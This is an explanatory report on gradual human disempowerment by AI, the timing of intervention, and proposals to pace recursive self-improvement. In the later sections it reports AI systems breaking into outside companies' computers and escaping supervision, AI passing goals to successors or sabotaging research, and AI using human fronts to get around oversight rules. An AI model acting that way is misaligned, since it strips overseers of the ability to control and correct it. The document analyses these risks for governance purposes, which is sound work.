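# Turning points in the loss of human influence to AI, and when intervention works best

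## What is meant by disempowerment, a tipping point and a point of no return

Gradual disempowerment is a possible effect of artificial intelligence (AI) in which people lose the power to shape their own future through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI systems, each of which seems sensible to whoever makes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea at length and contrasts it with the more familiar scenarios in which an AI system seizes control in one move. Unlike a sudden seizure, a slow loss may have no obvious date, and people who worry about it disagree over when to act and whether there is a point after which action fails or becomes much harder. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use a few terms differently.

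### Influence and its loss

Human influence here means people's practical ability, alone and through institutions, to shape important outcomes and to change arrangements they dislike. Both parts are equally important. A town whose buses follow routes planned by an AI system has lost little influence if the council can overrule the plan or replace the system next year. It has lost more if the council can't, even if the buses run better than before.

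*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control, a concept closely related to influence, as the ability to set goals one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. Control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody at some level. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without commanding each sheep. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone can be enough, and that a government may use AI to strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense. Any single measure of "human influence" therefore omits which people hold it.

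Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI system. It becomes dependence when people can no longer take the function back without unacceptable expense or disruption. Suppose a welfare office lets an AI system assess claims. In the first year, the office still employs its caseworkers and can easily return to the old procedure. Eight years on, the caseworkers have left, nobody has trained new ones, and the budget is based on using the system. The office has delegated the same task throughout, but it depends on the system only in the later years.

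Kulveit and colleagues consider people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They give two reasons why people have influence over large institutions. People act on institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this need keeps them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody is trying to steer them. AI that can replace human labour and thought weakens both sources of influence.

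That condition can take a relative or an absolute form. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but have less influence over society. Workers now receive around 60 percent of US national output. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that share falling towards zero while people live comfortably on capital income or state payments. The economy would boom but respond less and less to what people want. Elections would continue and public services might improve, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. People's cultural position would be comparable to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce and circulate more art than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

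In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or no one might find it worthwhile any longer to maintain the supply chains that keep people alive. The state might also treat its citizens as a security risk and govern them by rules that no human can follow.

Relative disempowerment can lead to harm, because people who no longer steer an economy can do little to stop it from later failing to meet their needs. It is also harder to put a date on than absolute disempowerment, because income and growth can keep rising while it happens.

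Neither form is permanent by definition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the word "permanent" for cases in which people have lost both meaningful influence and, for good, every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone does not qualify, nor does temporary delegation. Even a long failure to recover would not be enough to show permanence, which also requires an explanation of why recovery would remain impossible. I doubt that any existing argument about gradual disempowerment fully meets this standard.

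Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, but they list the thresholds for this among the open research questions.

### Three dates on one curve

"Turning point" is a loose word for three different things, and one made-up example is enough to separate them. Let H be the share of today's influence that people still hold after t years, and suppose that

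H = 1/(1 + e^(0.5(t − 10)))

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured such a curve. Sienicki and Sienicki also place human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and they stress that their scale is uncalibrated.

| Year | Influence left | Rate of loss (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 95% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 73% | 9.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 14 | 12% | 5.2 |

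The inflection point is when influence is declining fastest, and the loss slows after it. On this curve, it is at year 10, when half of the influence is gone.

The point of no return is the date after which a given actor with given means can no longer restore influence. Suppose the available means, such as laws, strikes and retraining, can reverse a loss of at most 12 percent. The point of no return is then year 6, when people still hold 88 percent of their influence and are losing it at less than half the eventual peak rate. Anyone who waits until the loss is fastest will act four years too late. Doubling the means, so that they can reverse a 24 percent loss, delays the date by less than two years because the loss is speeding up. If the means weaken as people lose influence, the date comes before year 6.

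A tipping point is a level past which a system's own feedback continues the change without further pressure. The curve alone does not show whether there is one, because two different processes could produce exactly these figures. In the first, each function that people hand over to AI makes the next one harder to keep. In the second, organisations adopt AI at different times, most of them around year 10, and the loss would stop as soon as they stopped adopting it. Only the first process can have a tipping point, so finding one requires knowledge of the mechanism as well as the trend.

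The tipping point can come before or after the point of no return. If feedback takes over once 5 percent of human influence is gone, the tipping point falls at about year 4, and for the next two years a determined actor could still undo the damage. If feedback takes over only at 27 percent, the tipping point falls at year 8, two years after the point of no return. During those two years, the loss would still stop if the pressure stopped, but the actor could no longer restore what was lost.

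Li, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, found that a tipping point can come before the point of no return. In their mathematical model, conditions worsen at a steady rate until the system's stable state vanishes. The system takes time to collapse, and for a while a rapid reversal of conditions can still save it. This window lasts longer when conditions worsen more slowly, doubling if they worsen at an eighth of the speed. The rescue assumes that somebody can reverse conditions quickly, which is much of what is in dispute in the case of AI.

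Scientists define tipping points in different ways. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) starts from a generic definition, a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can bring a significant change in its properties. It notes that many definitions also include abruptness and irreversibility, and it describes several mechanisms that can produce such behaviour. *Global Tipping Points* (2023), a report on tipping in the climate and in societies, defines tipping points mainly by self-perpetuating change and allows for ones that are slow or reversible. This report does the same, so a tipping point in human influence may be gradual, and passing it may be reversible. Passing one often brings hysteresis, which means that reversing the change takes more than removing the pressure that caused it, just as the welfare office that cancels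 its AI contract in year eight still has no caseworkers.

A point of no return, by contrast, always depends on how fast people can act and how much risk they will accept. For example, *The point of no return for climate action*, by Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, calculates the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees in 2100. For the same climate, that year is 2035 if the share of renewable energy rises by 2 percent a year, and 2045 if it rises by 5 percent a year. If governments will accept only a 5 percent risk of missing the target, the 2035 date becomes 2022.

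The same holds for AI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that once a government's capacity for human judgement falls below a critical level, institutions following ordinary incentives will not rebuild it, because that would mean diverting money from visible crises and competing with AI systems that decide faster. In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach that level in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with some standard ones, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are no better as forecasts than the year 6 above, but they illustrate how policy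 can change when a threshold is reached without changing the threshold itself.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If the point of no return can come while nearly everything still looks fine, the obvious advice is to act early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why that advice is hard to follow. While a technology is young, people could control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

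Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment, meaning that other investments, habits and institutions have grown up around the technology, so changing it means changing them too. Expectations alone can contribute to entrenchment. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's example of energy planners who forecast high growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast comes true. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that if firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they may stop investing in the human ability to do it, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary.

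The dilemma favours neither early nor late action, since it can be cited both by people who fear entrenchment and by people who fear clumsy regulation. It may also be too simple. Genus and Stirling report the objection that technology and society shape each other throughout, which leaves room for correction between the stages of ignorance and entrenchment. Collingridge did not think the situation hopeless. The remedies Genus and Stirling describe include keeping several technical options open, deciding in small steps, and preferring choices with low fixed costs when nobody can predict what a mistake would cost to correct.

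### Two claims in "early is more reversible"

People who favour early action often say that things are more reversible early on. They may mean that losses of influence are easier to reverse early. For example, the welfare office can take back the handling of its claims in the first year but not in the eighth. Or they may mean that early interventions are easier to undo. If a law requiring human caseworkers turns out to be a mistake, the legislature can repeal it more easily while it is new and little depends on it.

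The claims about reversing losses and repealing interventions are independent. A legislature might reverse an early loss with a constitutional amendment that works well and is very hard to repeal. Or it might pass a temporary rule that simply expires and restores nothing. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the other. If pilots who have relied on autopilot regain their skill after a month's practice, that shows some losses are easy to reverse, but not how readily governments repeal safety rules.

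People who act early know the least, so they are the most likely to choose the wrong remedy and have the most reason to want one they can reverse. Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions therefore applies to safeguards as much as to the technology. If early safeguards become entrenched, as technologies do, the case for acting early is somewhat weaker, even if every claim about early losses is true.

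### Four positions on timing

One view is that people should intervene before they come to depend on AI, while they still have the jobs, skills and bargaining power to resist. Another is that safeguards should focus on the point when AI research becomes automated, because AI systems that build their own successors could outpace every institution meant to check them. Those who would act later argue that premature remedies may do lasting damage, and that people should keep their options open until they know more about what AI does. Others would not look for a single point, since influence may decline gradually, at different times for different people and in different parts of life.

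## The case for acting before people depend on AI

People who want to act early point out that most ways of resisting a change work only while somebody needs the people resisting. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a soldier's refusal to fire matters to a government that relies on soldiers. If AI removes that need, people could lose these powers at about the time they most want to use them. Kulveit and colleagues set out this argument in detail.

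### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Firms make what households want because households have wages to spend, and a government that ruins its population also weakens itself. Similarly, cultural beliefs that stop people from working and feeding themselves have tended to disappear along with the groups that held them.

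David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and a co-author of the argument, explained the political part through history in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He argued that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. States that live on oil revenue are the usual evidence for what happens when governments no longer need their citizens.

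AI removes institutions' need for people without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does better will lose customers to a rival that uses AI. Ministries and armies face similar pressure from other countries. Competition also strengthens incentives that already harm people. For example, a company that profits from addictive products can use AI to make them more addictive.

People can lose influence to AI even if no system disobeys anyone. Much safety research aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think alignment would not be enough to prevent this loss, because even a perfectly obedient system can replace the workers whose labour gave an institution a reason to care about them.

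### Means of resistance that weaken with use of AI

If dockworkers handle all of a port's cargo, a strike closes the port, and the owners will pay a good deal to end it. Once machines handle 80 percent of the cargo, the same strike delays only a fifth of it, and the owners can wait. By then the dockworkers have much more reason to strike, because most of their colleagues have lost their jobs.

In the same way, boycotts lose force if businesses sell mainly to other automated businesses, and police officers who refuse orders have less influence if machines can do the policing. It is less clear that votes would lose force, because the right to vote doesn't legally depend on having a job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that governments respect votes partly because people could otherwise take actions such as rebelling or refusing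 to work. Duvenaud expects elections to continue but voters' choices to narrow. Politicians would promise to keep humans in charge of important decisions, then find that competition with other countries made the promise too hard to keep. Voters would then elect somebody who promised more, with the same result.

Duvenaud also thinks mass unemployment could provoke repression. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, a government might decide it could no longer tolerate the disruption. It would also have less to lose by restricting people's movements, since it would not need them to get to work.

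Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument because few of them work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. They live in countries that still need most other adults to work, so their influence may depend on those adults' bargaining power. But their case suggests that voting gives people some influence even if they don't work, so the argument is more convincing about strikes than about elections.

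### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on the state to win back influence they lose in the economy, because economic power also shapes politics and culture, which affect the economy in turn. Companies that gain from replacing people with AI can spend some of the gain on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier and on persuading the public to welcome it. Those laws and attitudes then bring the companies more revenue.

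An attempt to fix one part can also shift the burden to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state replaces the lost wages with a monthly payment. The payment protects household income, but it makes people dependent on the state just as the state's reasons for looking after them weaken. Employers no longer need these people, and the government, which once needed their taxes, now pays them and gets little back. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit uses the term "shell game" for a related habit of argument, in which people solve the problem in one system by assuming that another will keep working as it does now.

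State payments could also make citizens compete with one another. When people earn their own living, one person's success seldom leaves a neighbour worse off. Duvenaud compares people who share a fixed budget of state payments to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the others. Each group would have a reason to argue that other ways of life deserve less support. He concedes that people could instead campaign together for a larger budget.

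In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson raises a good objection to the idea of mutual reinforcement. He asks why the three systems wouldn't reinforce one another in people's favour, given that they start out serving people fairly well. Wealthy citizens would pay for culture that suits them and vote for governments that protect their wealth. Links between systems spread whatever change is strongest, so the argument holds only if the economic pressure to replace people is stronger than the forces that would correct it, and nobody has measured either.

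### Losing skills in advance

People may start to lose influence before AI can do their work. A student might consider training as a translator, which would take five years and then another ten years of earnings to repay. If she expects AI to take over translation in 20 years, the training is worth it. If she expects that in eight years, she will have only three years of earnings, so she chooses another career now. If enough students do the same, universities will close their translation courses. Employers will then find few translators to hire and turn to AI, even if the forecast was wrong.

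This is anticipatory disinvestment. Duvenaud expects investors to behave like the student and stop funding universities once automated alternatives seem likely to bring a better return. This resembles a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its depositors believe it will. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the bank run to argue that people's expectations about AI could also set off resistance to it.

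If anticipatory disinvestment is common, a government that waits until AI can do a job before protecting people's ability to do it may act too late. It would have to pay for training while demand for the skill was falling and the case for paying looked weakest. Some disinvestment would be sensible, though, because a student who avoids a profession that AI is likely to take over can learn something more useful. The argument for acting early applies to skills that people would need to take a function back from AI or to check how an AI system performs it.

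### What delay costs

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give a more general reason to act early. They treat AI and the institutions around it as a complex system, one with many interacting parts in which a small failure can spread widely. They argue that when a risk spreads fast and exponentially, each period of delay often multiplies the eventual harm, while early safeguards often add a roughly constant burden.

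Whether an early safeguard is worth having depends heavily on how fast the harm grows, as some invented figures show. Suppose a harm would cause a loss of 1 unit now and the loss doubles every year, while a safeguard that would prevent it uses up 1 unit a year. After five years the loss is 32 units and the safeguard has used 5, so the safeguard is worth having if the chance that the harm is real is above about 16 percent. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 10, and a 1 percent chance is enough. If the loss grows by only 1 unit a year, it is 6 units after five years, and the safeguard is worth having only if the chance is above about 83 percent.

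Kolt and colleagues' main analogy is a pandemic. Closing borders helps most before a disease has spread, when governments know least about it, and helps much less afterwards. The case for strong measures can weaken as evidence accumulates, because the measures have stopped working. Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence. For example, regulators might tighten safety standards when interim tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, without waiting for the final results. Kolt and colleagues also want rules that regulators can revise as they learn more.

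Their examples are mostly technical failures that spread, such as a fault in a widely used trading tool or in a system connected to critical infrastructure. A disease spreads exponentially because each patient infects others. The same reasoning applies to human influence only if each task that people hand to AI makes further handovers more likely. The arguments about mutual reinforcement and lost skills suggest this but do not prove it.

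The costs of early safeguards can also grow over time. If a rule slowed economic growth from 3 to 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 1 percent smaller after one year and 25 percent smaller after thirty. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that precaution gives up the gains from new technology, and claim only that cost-benefit analysis supports precaution in certain cases. Their argument applies best to low-cost safeguards against risks that spread through many connected systems.

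Mowshowitz adds that some steps can't be undone and some remedies take years to prepare. Once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to download, no later law can recall every copy. He would happily ask a well-aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment, but he worries that by then people will have given up many of the options it might recommend.

### What early action would involve

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of intervention, including measuring human influence, so that people can notice when it falls, and limiting the influence of AI. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and keep them in key sectors. Social norms could discourage systems that act with too much autonomy.

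The third is to strengthen human influence directly, with faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and rules that keep laws and official decisions understandable to humans. The fourth is to research what they call ecosystem alignment, or how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems could continue to serve people. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

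They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Limits do little unless most countries and companies adopt them, and the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Consider a rule that a human must approve every bank loan. While AI is only slightly better than loan officers, the rule costs a bank little. If AI later makes far better decisions in seconds, the bank has a strong incentive to hire a clerk who signs off on whatever the AI decides. Mowshowitz expects much human oversight to end up this way, because overseers who can't follow the decisions will know that their employer may replace them if they slow things down. He also expects AI systems to find people willing to act as fronts for them where the law requires a human.

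The example suggests that passing a rule early is not enough. The rule is easiest to adopt while AI is weak, but the pressure on it grows as AI improves. Early limits would therefore mainly allow time for the other measures, and their value depends on how well people use that time.

### Would people who own AI keep their influence?

The most developed objection is about ownership. Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but notes that people will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy could push those wages down to running costs, leaving them nothing to save. Failing that, governments could tax their income at more than 50 percent. AI could also manage investments for people who know nothing about investing. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz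 quotes, likewise expects widespread human ownership and lasting "checks and balances".

Mowshowitz replies that owners will not keep control for long, because those who insist on supervising their AI systems will lose to competitors who let theirs run freely. In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit points to Britain, where the tax authority collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in it. Duvenaud adds the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

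These precedents are weaker than they look. Another commenter points out that Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and their successors drove out James II, so later kings had good reason to give way. The wealth that the aristocrats missed out on went to industrialists, who were people and could own factories. AI systems generally can't own property, so for wealth to pass to them, owners would have to stop exercising their rights or legislators would have to give AI systems rights. Davidson would also want a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company unless there were strong evidence that the AI was well aligned. This makes a ban on AI ownership one of the less controversial early measures. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, but admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the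 income forever.

Ownership protects only people who own something. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that labour is spread across the population, since nobody can accumulate brains, whereas a few people hold most capital and fewer still own AI services, so full automation would increase inequality by default. Davidson similarly thinks the plausible versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of major states and AI companies would lose their power.

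Someone with no job, no capital and no way to put pressure on the government has lost influence, whether power has passed to AI systems or to billionaires. But the difference affects the point of no return, which depends on who is acting. A small elite might still be able to change course long after everyone else has lost the means to make it do so.

### Would redistribution be enough?

Davidson proposes a partial answer to the worry about dependence on the state. The government would tax AI, give every citizen some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Citizens would then live on their own assets and not need new payments every year.

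Kulveit objects that property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson asks why that is any worse than today, when people rely on the state to protect their wages and savings. The best answer in the discussion is that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Without wages, people would have nothing to fall back on if the state failed them even once.

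The tax may also be hard to collect. Companies already reduce their taxes by describing spending as investment, and AI-run businesses might do this better. A more serious problem is that Davidson's plan has to be passed by a legislature that still answers to people without capital. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning when it argues that governments should tax AI use, measured in the small units of text that models process, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. So although Davidson's plan is an alternative to restricting AI, it also gives governments a reason to act early.

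### Would AI advisers help people resist?

Davidson's other main objection is that people will have AI to help them. If alignment succeeds, leaders could ask truthful, highly capable AI advisers whether their current course will cost them their power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so not many people would have to agree on a change. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the others for breaking a deal. Ordinary citizens could have AI representatives to defend their political interests.

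Duvenaud grants that solving alignment might be enough. But he worries that competition happens at many levels at once and that agreements to restrain it could remain difficult, so people might see the danger and still fail to avoid it. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI systems capable of organising an effective protest. Leaders can already get excellent human advice, yet many appoint bad advisers.

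Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own position. In this scenario, companies find that flattering AI sells better than truthful AI, and governments prefer systems that justify what they are already doing. Two rival countries fail to agree on jointly training an AI system because neither country's AI can verify the other's without inspecting its code and training data, which neither government will allow. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely on a large scale. He argued that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this honesty may carry over to other subjects. Advisers would help most where people don't see the danger, and least where people see it but each still gains by carrying on.

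Some writers question whether handing over decisions to AI would be a loss. Davidson thinks that well-aligned AI could govern better than selfish and often incompetent humans. An essay published by Forethought recommends handing decisions to AI systems capable of moral reflection. It answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings. Duvenaud responds that existing people should make that choice deliberately rather than be pushed into it by competition. If so, even people who expect to hand over decisions have a reason to keep the power to refuse.

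Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition, although new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to weaken, and they may underestimate how much anger the first large wave of job losses would cause. A backlash at that stage could stop the process while strikes and boycotts were still effective. A later one might achieve little except to provoke the crackdown that Duvenaud fears. Jedlička's criticism therefore gives some reason to hope that people will act early, but it does not justify waiting.

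## The case for guarding the moment AI research automates itself

A public backlash takes time to turn into law. Some researchers, company heads and officials fear that this time could run out suddenly if AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, so they would concentrate safeguards on that point. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help. The company thinks this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

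Several prominent people voiced versions of this fear in late 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. He warned that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, described a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AI systems had also broken into outside companies' computers that year, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called these incidents a "preview" of losing control of AI in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026). The incidents show that AI systems can escape supervision, but not that they can build better versions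 of themselves.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI models already write code, design experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. A better model does this work faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of its model, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and the total stays under two years however many generations the company builds. But the easy discoveries may come first. If each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation takes 12 months and nothing accelerates. If each needs three times as much, the generations take 12, 18 and then 27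 months.

The tipping point comes when AI starts to speed up research by more than its growing difficulty slows it down. Progress would stop eventually, since no computer is infinitely fast, but it could go a long way first.

As long as AI research still needs people, they limit how fast it can go. If they must do half of the work at human speed, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace of research. If they must do 10 percent, the limit is tenfold, and at 1 percent it is a hundredfold. Automating the last tenth of the work could therefore matter far more than automating the first half, and a company might see only modest gains for years before a sudden acceleration. Chips could also limit the pace, because a large experiment takes the same time to run however quickly AI came up with it.

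### Why people could lose influence quickly

Governments work at a pace that suits human research. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can regulate an industry that releases one new generation of AI systems a year, but not one that releases six while the bill is in committee.

Checking the work also becomes harder. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham in November 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a German-language account of the same letter, puts the number of AI agents working at once on Anthropic's internal platform at about 30,000, and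 no staff could read everything that many agents do.

While people direct AI research, they can notice a fault in one model and correct it in the next. Once AI systems direct it, they might pass the fault on, or deliberately give their successors their own goals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to sabotage research in this way as a danger in itself and argues for delaying it.

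Automation would also weaken the researchers, one of the few groups that can pressure an AI company from inside. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Their employers can't easily ignore or replace them now, but they would lose that leverage if AI did their research.

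However, a tipping point in AI progress would lead to a loss of human influence only if methods of control also fell behind. People could stay in charge through very rapid progress if the systems reliably did what people wanted. The AI Security Institute's warning makes it plausible that these methods will fall behind, but it rests on a lack of evidence that they will keep working, which doesn't show that they will fail.

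### From automated coding to superhuman research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, divides the process into milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. A later one is top-expert-dominating AI, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to pace AI, cites the group's estimate that getting from one to the other would take 1.5 years at full speed.

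Those 18 months are the main reason to guard this point. A government that waited for the first milestone before designing its safeguards would have about a year and a half to agree on them, pass them and train inspectors. By the end of that period, the AI systems would be better than their inspectors at nearly everything.

The group's dates are much less certain than its milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. A few months later, in early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Gan reports that the group's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the length of the dangerous period, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. So even forecasters who expect a fast transition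 give about a one in ten chance that it will take several years or longer.

### Four ways to slow the loop

Lifland and colleagues propose four options for the United States, and would start with the simplest.

The first is a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute (the working time of their chips) to run existing models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training can replace it.

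The second option would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because it is hard to tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would also give its rivals the improvements.

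The third would limit which models may do AI research. For example, a company might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It could keep building better models, but it couldn't immediately use each one to develop the next. Lifland and colleagues would choose either this limit or the minimum shares, not both.

The fourth would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1 percent a month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if regulators run it well, because companies could go faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. They also consider it the easiest to abuse or get wrong, since the assessments are subjective.

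The example figure of 1 percent a month is less strict than it looks. A company that stayed at that level for 18 months would have about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With five such companies and independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 60 percent. A limit that protected people well through the whole transition would have to be much lower, and it is doubtful that anyone could measure such small risks.

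All four options depend on knowing what companies do with their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could evade nearly any limit on research by running forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He would therefore begin with regular reports on compute use, checked by outside auditors.

### How long a delay?

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used the time for safety research. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the best time to slow down is shortly before the threshold, when models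 are advanced enough for researchers to learn something from them and people can still act on the findings. That differs from the case for acting before people depend on AI, in which waiting mostly wastes bargaining power.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

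Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. Häggström had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and changed the 50 to 85 after reading the second essay. As an optimistic case, Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, and six of nine months would total four and a half years. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models can continue the research during each wait.

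A waiting period limits how short a generation can become, an advantage that the totals don't show. In the example where generations shrink from 12 months to 6 months, 3 months and then 6 weeks, a 90-day wait would have little effect at first and a large one later, when the loop would otherwise run fastest. A 14-day wait would begin to matter only when people had almost no time left to intervene.

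Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. The project's own estimates, cited by Gan, show why he thinks an American slowdown would not be enough. They put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They consider this delay "most likely insufficient" and would use the year to put a more durable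 policy in place.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about what one country can do. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Once AI does the research, which is the change that makes a slowdown seem necessary, more compute also means more researchers and more experiments at once. A country that slows down could therefore make up ground later, provided it keeps its advantage in chips.

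These proposals are all called "pacing", but they range from a two-week wait to a halt lasting years. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the term means in practice, and warns that policymakers who want pacing quickly will choose a flawed version.

### Is the threshold near?

Companies' own figures suggest that AI's share of the research is growing quickly. ai-monitor lists several from the AI Security Institute's letter. AI leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. At OpenAI, the average researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of AI work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. AI agents finish almost half of OpenAI's research tasks that take several hours without human help.

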